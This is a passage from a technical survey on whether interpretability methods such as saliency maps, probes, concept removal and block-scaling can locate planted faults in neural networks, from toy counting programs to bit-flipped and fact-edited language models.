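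The background bug gave the most encouraging result. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, so it had learned the shortcut. A strict mask assigns all the attribution to the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Against the lenient mask, VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98.

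The lenient mask is a weak standard because it uses the method's own map of the empty background. A method that only traced edges would do well, since the bamboo has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it. The published scores also come only from the faulty network, and without scores from a healthy one, we can't tell whether the maps responded to the bug.

The label bug, in which some training images had the wrong label, was harder to detect with saliency maps, probably because a wrong label doesn't change how an image looks. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the model, looked more promising. In a small trial, finding a mislabelled image this way required checking 11% of the training set on average.

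With the input bug, how similar the saliency maps appear depends on the measure. When a network trained on handwritten digits received images of clothing, its gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of 0.001. Both networks' maps showed the garment's outline, but their rankings of its pixels were almost uncorrelated. Guided Backprop was an exception, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

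### People relied on the predictions

The researchers also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
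|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Participants also rejected a model with a re-initialised last layer and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds, but because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The label bug here randomised every training label, instead of 10% as in the comparison of maps.

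The model trained on misleading backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and participants could presumably learn little about the fault from the predictions. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they did not reject this model as firmly as the others. With Integrated Gradients, its average rating was 3.05, slightly above the healthy model's 2.81.

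Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that measuring accuracy is enough to detect the weight bugs. Explanations are more useful for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Why some maps ignore later layers

The weight bug is nevertheless the most relevant of the four to error attribution. It comes from an earlier check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, but not those from Guided Backprop.

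Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input image shows through even when the gradients are noise.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, worked out why many modified back-propagation methods fail. Several of these methods use a rule under which each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions. For one layer, this amounts to multiplying by a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, so the map is

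$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ v$$

where $v$ is the relevance at the output. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying this by any $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

which always points along $c$. The later layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and the scale disappears when the map is normalised for display.

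Convergence can be fast. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. After five layers, relevance that started entirely at the first neuron is split into 0.502 for the first and 0.498 for the second. Starting at the second neuron swaps these values. The two maps are practically the same, although they explain different outputs.

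Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on real networks. For the affected methods, maps explaining the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. DeepLIFT was the only modified back-propagation method to pass, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Guided Backprop fails for a different reason, which is that it tends to reconstruct the input. Sixt and colleagues also found that a bug in the 2018 code had kept Guided Backprop's maps from changing when early layers were randomised, though the method really is insensitive to later layers.

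*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested Guided Backprop on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that it passed. But the study compared networks trained on different tasks, so their early layers could differ as well as their later ones, and a method that ignores later layers could still pass.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after all the weights were randomised, but the overlap between the two maps' top 10% of image patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give.

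Re-initialising the last layer is an extreme example of a processing fault, because the earlier layers still represent the image as before. A map that ignores later layers will miss it. A difference between such a map and the one from a healthy twin would point to a fault in an earlier layer, but matching maps could mean either a late fault or no fault.

Methods that respond to every layer have the opposite problem, because a fault in any layer can change their maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell almost to zero after the last layer was randomised and stayed there as lower layers were randomised too. The score therefore didn't show how far the damage extended. A method must pass this check to find faults in the weights, but passing isn't evidence that it can locate them.

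### Cues the tester doesn't know about

The researchers in the background test knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more realistic case of a tester who doesn't know where the fault is in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue.

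They first checked that each network used its cue, by measuring how often adding it changed the prediction to the associated class $j$:

$$P\big(f(x_{\text{with cue}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as faulty if this value was above 0.85 and as healthy if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table gives the SSIM between the saliency maps of tagged dog photographs and a mask that marks only the tag.

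| Method | Faulty network | Healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The healthy network did not rely on the tag, yet its maps resembled the mask about as closely as the faulty network's did. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could easily diagnose a fault that wasn't there. The maps distinguished the two networks better on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the healthy one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

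In a second user study, with 200 people, those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only people who rejected it were those who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on concepts the user chooses.

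Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these SSIM scores are hard to interpret. In their toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct mask, while a perfect map scored 1. They instead trained a classifier to predict from a map whether the network it came from relied on a cue. For each cue, they trained the classifier on maps from 70 faulty and 70 healthy networks and tested it on maps from 30 new networks of each kind.

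With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. On the second set, it succeeded even with cue-free images from unrelated classes, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault. The maps therefore contained information that people missed. But extracting it required 140 networks whose condition was already known, which a tester facing a natural error would rarely have.

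### Disputes over the expected region

A planted cue is valid ground truth only if the network learned to use it. Idahl and colleagues recommend checking that a network trained with the cue does much worse on the original data. In one example, they removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from the training set. On test reviews containing the word, accuracy fell to 47.5%, so the network had learned the cue. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews were affected, so someone inspecting randomly chosen explanations would probably miss the cue.

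Even a cue that passes this check may be only part of what the network uses. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for an answer, but the network may still have used the animal when there was one. The strict mask would penalise a map that correctly assigned some importance to both.

Masks drawn by people are even less reliable, because they mark what a network should use, which may not be what it does use. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two versions of a chest X-ray classifier, rewarding one for Grad-CAM maps inside the region marked by radiologists and the other for maps outside it. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, 93% of maps from one version peaked in the marked region, compared with 0% from the other, although both versions classified equally well.

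Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly evaluate the model, not the explanation method. That conclusion may be too strong, because the training rewarded the maps directly and could have changed them without changing what the classifier relied on. Either way, a low score isn't enough to tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours from MRI scans. In one version, they also trained it to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. They measured separately how well the maps matched the tumours and whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

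| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel is in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total score in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Restoring top pixels first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting top pixels first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing top regions first (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the maps described the network better. The differences in those tests were no larger than the variation between subsets of patients, so a small gain or loss is still possible. The study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. Akter and colleagues also note that earlier researchers could predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A faithful map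 might therefore correctly highlight those parts.

### What a map shows about the stage of an error

In the counting example, we know what the network uses. On "x a x b", the last output is 1/2 in the healthy network and 3/4 in both damaged ones. We can make a simple saliency map by replacing each token with "b" in turn and recording how far this output falls.

| Network | x | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
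| Healthy twin | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Encoding fault | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Processing fault | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

A tester can correctly conclude that the damaged networks count the "a" and the healthy one doesn't. This shows which part of the input is involved in the error but not which stage is faulty, because the two damaged networks give the same output for every input. LIME and SHAP have the same limitation if they work on tokens. A classifier like the one by Cardozo and colleagues, trained to recognise the stage from these maps, could do no better than chance on this pair.

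Gradients contain more information before they are reduced to one score per token. Among the embedding dimensions that identify tokens, the gradient at the second position lies along the dimension for "x" with the encoding fault and along the dimension for "a" with the processing fault. Its size is the same with either fault, so a map that reports only size doesn't show this difference in direction. To use the direction, a tester has to know which dimension represents which token. Tracr labels the dimensions in the counting example, but an ordinary trained network has no such labels.

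## Testing probes

A probe can supply such labels even for a trained network, because it learns from examples which directions in the network's vectors represent a chosen property. The inference being tested is that an error arose between two consecutive layers if a probe can read the property at the first but not the second. Lindner and colleagues proposed checking probe results on compiled networks.

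### Probes on the counting example

Suppose the property is whether the token at a position is really an "x". The tester trains a linear probe at several points in each network, with the true tokens as labels. The table shows how often the best probe correctly distinguishes an "a" from an "x" in random strings where both are equally common.

| Where the probe reads | Healthy twin | Encoding fault | Processing fault |
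|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the embedding | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Residual stream after the first MLP | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Residual stream after the second attention block | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Output of the first attention block (idle) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Output of the first MLP | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With the encoding fault, "a" and "x" have the same vector, so the probe can only guess between them. They differ in the input but not after the embedding, so the tester can correctly infer that the error is in the embedding table. The tester has to check the probe's results for "a" and "x" separately, though. If all four tokens are equally common, the probe is right 75% of the time overall, the same as always answering "not x".

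The inference fails with the processing fault. The faulty MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` for both tokens, but the embedding has already put the token's identity into the residual stream, and nothing erases it. The probe can therefore read the identity at every layer and scores 100%, so the tester concludes that the broken MLP works. The same can happen in any transformer, because components add to the stream and early information often remains there after a later error.

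Probing the MLP's output instead of the whole stream reveals the fault, because the two tokens can be told apart in the MLP's input but not in its output. But the same is true of the idle attention block, even in the healthy twin. The tester therefore needs to use either the program or the twin to determine what each component should write.

A tester can also train the probe on the healthy twin and apply it unchanged to the damaged network. After the first MLP, the twin records an "x" both in the token dimensions and in `is_x`, so the probe gives weight to both. If it is the linear classifier with the widest margin, it gives an "x" a score of 1 and every other token −1. In the network with the processing fault, the two records don't match for "a", which raises the score of "a" from −1 to −1/7. The score is still below zero, so the probe classifies "a" as "not x" and its accuracy stays at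 100%. Only a tester who looks at the scores would notice the change at the first MLP.

### Readable and used information

The probe passes the processing fault because it reads information that the rest of the network no longer uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that such information can be common. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still read tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses.

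Much of this came from word embeddings already trained on other text. In a separate comparison, starting from random embeddings lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy again depended little on whether tense could help with the task.

Ravichander and colleagues built a synthetic task with pairs of strings of "a" and "b" to control exactly what a property could contribute. The answer is yes if the second string starts with the same letter as the first. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter, following a different rule in each of four datasets.

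| Dataset | Strings that received a "c" | Use of the "c" for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | None |
| Uncorrelated | First strings that start with "a" | Related to the input but not to the answer |
| Partial | First and second strings that start with "a" | Part of an alternative solution |
| Full | Both strings whenever the answer is yes | A complete shortcut |

In all four datasets, a probe detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Larger probes were not necessarily more accurate. Smaller networks kept less information about the "c" but did the task equally well, so a property may disappear because the network lacks the capacity to keep information the task doesn't require. If such a property disappears between two layers, that doesn't necessarily mean an error occurred there.

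Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure to read a property can be more informative than its success. Later results limit how far a tester can rely on such failures. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), the best linear probe read the values of a program's variables with only 30.87% accuracy, although the network performed well and patching could trace the information through it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a linear probe can miss a property represented nonlinearly.

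Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between probe accuracy and causal effect within one network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the vectors at the objects' positions with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the total was hard to read from the vectors at these positions, yet patching them could change the answer from 1 to 2. This patching often didn't restore the full count in images with three or four objects, so the middle-layer vectors seem to carry something related to the total but not the exact number.

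Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small networks that predict closing brackets, a task whose relevant variables are easy to calculate. A probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not lower accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random attention connection lowered it by 1.4.

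These networks may still use depth. Other interventions indicated that the depth directions help determine where the second layer attends, so the removal may have come too late to matter. When a probe can read a property that the network doesn't appear to use, a tester should therefore also try removing the property earlier.

### When the probe solves the task itself

A probe can also score well by learning the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task, which gives every distinct word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Their measure of selectivity is

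$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In tests on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

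Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise labels. A tester who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the second layer holds slightly less grammatical information.

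A probe that performs the missing computation is a worse problem for processing faults. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a network on two arithmetic tasks, each of which used two of three input numbers. Linear probes could read only the intermediate values that the current task needed, but nonlinear probes could also read the one it didn't need, possibly by calculating it from traces of the input number. Similarly, if a network represents 67 and 28 correctly but adds them wrongly, a powerful enough probe could calculate 95 itself and hide the fault.

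Control tasks assume that a network's vectors cannot contain the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. But a vector that identifies a word already determines the random label given to that word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task. The probe was the worst in the study by selectivity, but the other experiments suggested the opposite.

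The counting example is an extreme case. A linear probe can learn any labelling of four tokens perfectly, so in the healthy network the control score is 100% and the selectivity for "is this an x" is zero, even though the embedding contains the answer.

### Removing the property

Removing a property from a model's representations and observing how the output changes gives more direct evidence that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test, and it got about 94% of them right before any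 deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered. Probes could easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. The random deletions are needed to interpret these results, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

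Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and then probed the later ones. After they removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes could read them again in later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently make the property readable again from what remains. A property that is unreadable at one layer may therefore still be present, which undermines the inference from one layer to the next.

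Removal can also affect more than the intended property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that interventions that changed a property more completely generally damaged other properties more. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to unrelated features even in a setup designed to favour the relevant one. Deleting a probe's directions can therefore damage those features too, and a tester may attribute the resulting errors to the wrong property.

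Breaking the probe into smaller features can separate these effects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

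In the counting example, the tester can delete the four token dimensions after the first MLP without changing any network's outputs, because the attention head reads only `is_x` and the positions. In the healthy twin, a probe can still identify an "x" from `is_x`. In the network with the processing fault, the probe's accuracy at telling "a" from "x" drops from 100% to 50%, so its earlier perfect score came from information the network had stopped using.

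### Probes for injected perturbations

Some recent experiments on language models do have a known site. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the model's internal values at every word of one sentence. They then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the internal values at the last token of the prompt. They also asked the model to name the sentence.

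The location in this experiment is a group of token positions, not a layer or component. The researchers injected the vector at a fixed layer in each setting and always read the main results at layer 24, so the results don't show whether a probe can identify the layer where something went wrong.

| Network and injection layer | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
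| Fully trained, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The disturbance was very large, with an injected vector four times as long as a typical internal vector. The probe also had an advantage, because it trained on 288 labelled examples while the model had none. Even so, the injection layer had a strong effect, so a model that fails to report a disturbance at one layer may still be able to report one at another.

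The probe could sometimes identify the perturbed sentence even before the network was trained. With random initial weights, it scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In three other random networks, Rubin and colleagues injected a vector eight times the typical length and left out the question about altered sentences. The probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later. Without an injection, it scored about 11%.

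An untrained network cannot inspect itself, so the architecture alone must pass on some trace of where the disturbance was. Reading this trace with a probe doesn't show that the network recognises the disturbance or that a particular computation has failed.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a vector at one of ten token positions in three models, then grouped the vectors at the final token by similarity, layer by layer. At layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, the groups suddenly began to match the position of the injection. The injection was in an earlier layer, and attention heads in layer 24 brought information about its position to the final token. A tester who took the first layer where the position was readable as the origin would have mistaken a layer that moved the information for the one where the vector was injected.

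Separate heads in earlier layers affected whether the models reported a disturbance at all. When the researchers restored those heads to their undisturbed values, the models often answered "none", even when the later heads still supplied the position. An answer of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the model.

### Diagnosing a failed sum

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used decoding to diagnose natural errors. They asked the language models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which gave the models more positions to compute in. They read the internal values with the logit lens, combining the scores from all filler positions in the upper half of the layers. The lens has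 no weights trained on sums, so it can't do the addition itself, as a powerful probe might.

The table shows how often the correct values were among the two highest-scoring numbers, with ten dots as filler.

| Model and answer | Both numbers to be added | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, correct | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, correct | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 81.8% | 0.7% |

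When the models were wrong, they had usually represented both numbers but not their sum. Brauer and colleagues conclude that retrieval worked and the addition failed. They think the two numbers scored higher on wrong answers because the sum was not competing with them for the top two places. The pattern was different in a task that required a letter from the name of a capital city. The right city was among the top two decoded words for 58.3% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 47.9% of its wrong ones, so some of the errors probably began with retrieval.

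This is a plausible diagnosis of the faulty stage, and the difference between the two tasks suggests that the method doesn't always identify the same one. But the missing sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to rank the right one highly just before answering. The sum could also be present in a form the lens can't read. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tests this possibility by comparing what a trained linear probe recovers at each layer with what the model's own output matrix exposes.

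It matters more whether the addition received the numbers that the lens found. Brauer and colleagues partly tested this by copying stored values from one question's filler into another's. For the first number, copying just the 12 positions where it was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53. But they used pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly, so when it answered wrongly, the readable numbers might have been unused copies, like the token identity in the counting example.

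A probe meant to identify which stage of a calculation failed could be tested on three damaged versions of a network that normally adds correctly. The first version replaces one retrieved number everywhere. The second keeps both numbers correct but adds them wrongly. The third corrupts only the copy of a number that the addition receives and leaves another readable copy intact. If the three versions make about equally many mistakes, the experimenter can count how often the probe identifies the right stage. The third version would probably look like a failed addition, even though the addition would be working properly on a wrong number.

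### Controls for a probe test

The following controls cover the main ways in which a probe can mislead a tester:

- **Compare with simple baselines.** These include the most common answer and a probe trained on shuffled labels. If some positions have the property more often than others, the tester should shuffle the labels within each position, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did. Otherwise the probe may only be learning where a vector came from.
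- **Run the probe without a fault.** Rubin and colleagues found that probes on a trained network scored about 14% with no injection, slightly but significantly above chance. They could not explain it, so they compared the other scores with this figure as well as with 11.1%.
- **Use a network with random weights.** This shows how much information the architecture passes on without any learned computation.
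- **Vary the probe's power.** If only a nonlinear probe can read a result, it may be calculating that result from the inputs.
- **Probe each component's input and output.** The tester should compare both with the healthy twin, and also apply a probe trained on the twin without retraining it.
- **Change the text and its format.** In random networks, Rubin and colleagues' probes identified the altered sentence in 21 to 29% of trials with new numbered sentences. Without the numbers, they fell to about chance.
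- **Intervene on what the probe reads.** Removing or patching those directions should affect the output more than doing the same to equally many random directions.
- **Plant a fault that leaves the property readable.** The processing fault in the counting example does this, and a method that looks only for disappearing information will miss it.

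## Finding planted damage in pretrained language models

Since late 2025, several groups have altered pretrained language models at a known location and tested whether a procedure could find it. These experiments test the recovery of faults rather than circuits. The models are realistic, but most of the faults are large enough to break them.

### Flipped bits, with and without a clean copy

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and flipping one bit can change the weight enormously. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, flipped single bits in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried to find the damaged block (one layer's attention heads and MLP). They chose bits that an attack algorithm had rated as especially harmful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 61% to 3.2% in the smaller model and from 69% to 3.9% in the larger one. Random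 guessing would score about 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped producing usable answers.

**With a clean copy**, the procedure runs both models on the same text and measures how far their internal values have diverged after each block $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = 1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\, h_\ell^{\text{damaged}}\right)$$

Rounding makes even two runs of the clean model differ slightly, so Karamat and colleagues set a threshold above 99.9% of those differences. The earliest block where $d_\ell$ exceeds the threshold is the first faulty one, and any later jump in $d_\ell$ marks another. Within a faulty block, they compare the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, then the individual matrices, and finally the weights of the matrix that differs.

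This method found the right site every time, in tests on four blocks of each model with flips in two MLP matrices and three attention matrices per block. It could hardly fail, because the first real difference between a damaged model and its undamaged copy has to be at the fault.

**Without a clean copy**, the procedure multiplies one block's contribution to the residual stream by a factor $\alpha$ and watches the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability:

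$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \alpha F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

It repeats this for eight values of $\alpha$, four from 0.6 to 0.9 and four from 1.1 to 1.4, and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives the block sensitivity score:

$$\mathrm{BSS}(\ell) = \sum_{\alpha}\left|\mathrm{Loss}(\ell,\alpha) - \mathrm{Loss}_{\text{base}}\right|$$

To decide whether a block's score is unusual, Karamat and colleagues subtract the median score over all blocks and divide by 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. They call a block faulty if the result is above 6. If there may be several faults, they switch off the faulty block's contribution and start again.

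| Model | Damaged block, one per test | Tests that named the true block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3, 5, 9, 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3, 9, 15, 28 | 4 of 4 |

The procedure also found both faults in two examples that each had two damaged blocks. On the undamaged 3B model, no block exceeded even a threshold of 3. With only 64 exam questions, the procedure ranked the damaged block first in all four tests on the smaller model.

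Karamat and colleagues report eight successes out of eight, which is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 68%. They also planted only high-impact faults, so the result doesn't cover flips that make a model slightly worse.

The score adds absolute values, so it ignores whether the loss rises or falls, a weakness that these tests didn't expose. When Karamat and colleagues weakened a damaged block, the loss fell, and when they strengthened it, the loss rose sharply. That difference is good evidence that the block is doing harm. Suppose both weakening and strengthening a healthy but important block raise the loss by 0.3. That block gets the same score as a damaged one where weakening lowers the loss by 0.3 and strengthening raises it by 0.3.

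### Scaling the blocks of the counting example

The counting example illustrates this procedure when one component feeds the next. Multiplying the first block's marks by $\alpha$ multiplies every output by $\alpha$, and so does multiplying the second block's averages by $\alpha$. The table gives the change in the summed squared error on "x a x b".

| Factor applied to either block | Healthy twin | Either damaged network |
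|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| 1.2 | +0.08 | +0.55 |

The sign of the change shows that a network is damaged, because weakening a block helps only in the damaged networks. But the two blocks always tie, whichever fault is present. With the processing fault, the second block only passes on the error from the first, yet it scores just as high. With the encoding fault, both blocks work properly, and the fault is in an embedding table that the procedure never scales.

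Ties like this should be rarer in a large language model. Much of the information in the residual stream bypasses any given block, so scaling a later block usually leaves most of an earlier fault's effect in the stream. The procedure should therefore work best when the damaged block adds its error directly to the stream, and worst when a later block turns a small error into a large one.

### Memorised text in chosen neurons

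In the INJ benchmark, Chang and colleagues train text sequences into chosen neurons, and a method has to find those neurons, which are a much smaller target than a block. The natural score is recall, the share of the chosen neurons that the method lists. A random list of 1% of the neurons would have a recall of about 1%.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* reports that methods derived from network pruning did well, and singles out one called Hard Concrete. Pruning methods identify which parts a network can do without, so they also rank the parts that matter.

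Chang and colleagues paired INJ with a second benchmark, DEL, which measures practical usefulness. Removing the neurons a method picked often damaged the model's memory of other sequences too, so a neuron can help store a passage and still be a poor target for repair.

### Finding an edited layer from its weights

Methods for editing facts also leave a change at a known place. ROME, for example, makes a low-rank change, $W' = W + u v^\top$, to one MLP matrix. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector $v$. In Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, the researchers reasoned that such an edit could pull the rows of $W$ towards a common direction. For each layer, they therefore computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows:

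$$\mathrm{pcs}(W) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

This method works without the original weights or a list of facts that someone may have changed. Edits to one type of fact raised the score more than 175-fold in GPT2-XL, and edits to another type raised it more than 25-fold in GPT-J. The edited layers were easy to tell from the unedited ones in both models, but the score hardly changed in Llama 3.

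The difference comes from the signs in $u$. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction along $v$, but in Llama 3 about half moved each way. If the edit is large enough to dominate the rows and a share $p$ of them moves one way, the average similarity is about $(2p-1)^2$. This gives 0.36 for an 80–20 split and 0 for an even split, where the positive and negative similarities cancel.

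Ignoring the signs of the similarities would stop them from cancelling, but that might not be enough, because the edit is also less prominent in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues compared the rows of each edit with those of the strongest single component of the edited matrix, and the highest similarity averaged 0.98 in GPT2-XL but 0.20 in Llama 3.

The researchers don't report how often the highest-scoring layer in this test was the edited one. The study's much higher headline figures are for other tasks. One method identified the new, false answer with up to 99% accuracy, and another reversed up to 94% of edits, but both started from a matrix that the researchers already knew had been edited.

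The reversal method removes the matrix's strongest components, on the assumption that they contain the edit. In Llama 3, removing 15 components restored the original next word for 80% of the facts. The method could therefore repair most edits in this model when the edited layer was known, although the similarity score did not help identify that layer.

A third test may work on more models. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the strongest components from a matrix and counted the different continuations the model produced for the same text. The average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights in GPT-J, and 1.84 and 1.36 in Llama 3. To find which layer was edited, a tester would have to compare layers with one another, and unedited layers may also differ in their sensitivity.

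The results also depend on the editing method. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. The method for naming the false answer was right on less than 3% of these edits, and undoing them required removing hundreds or thousands of components. An edit spread across so many components could also be harder to trace to a layer.

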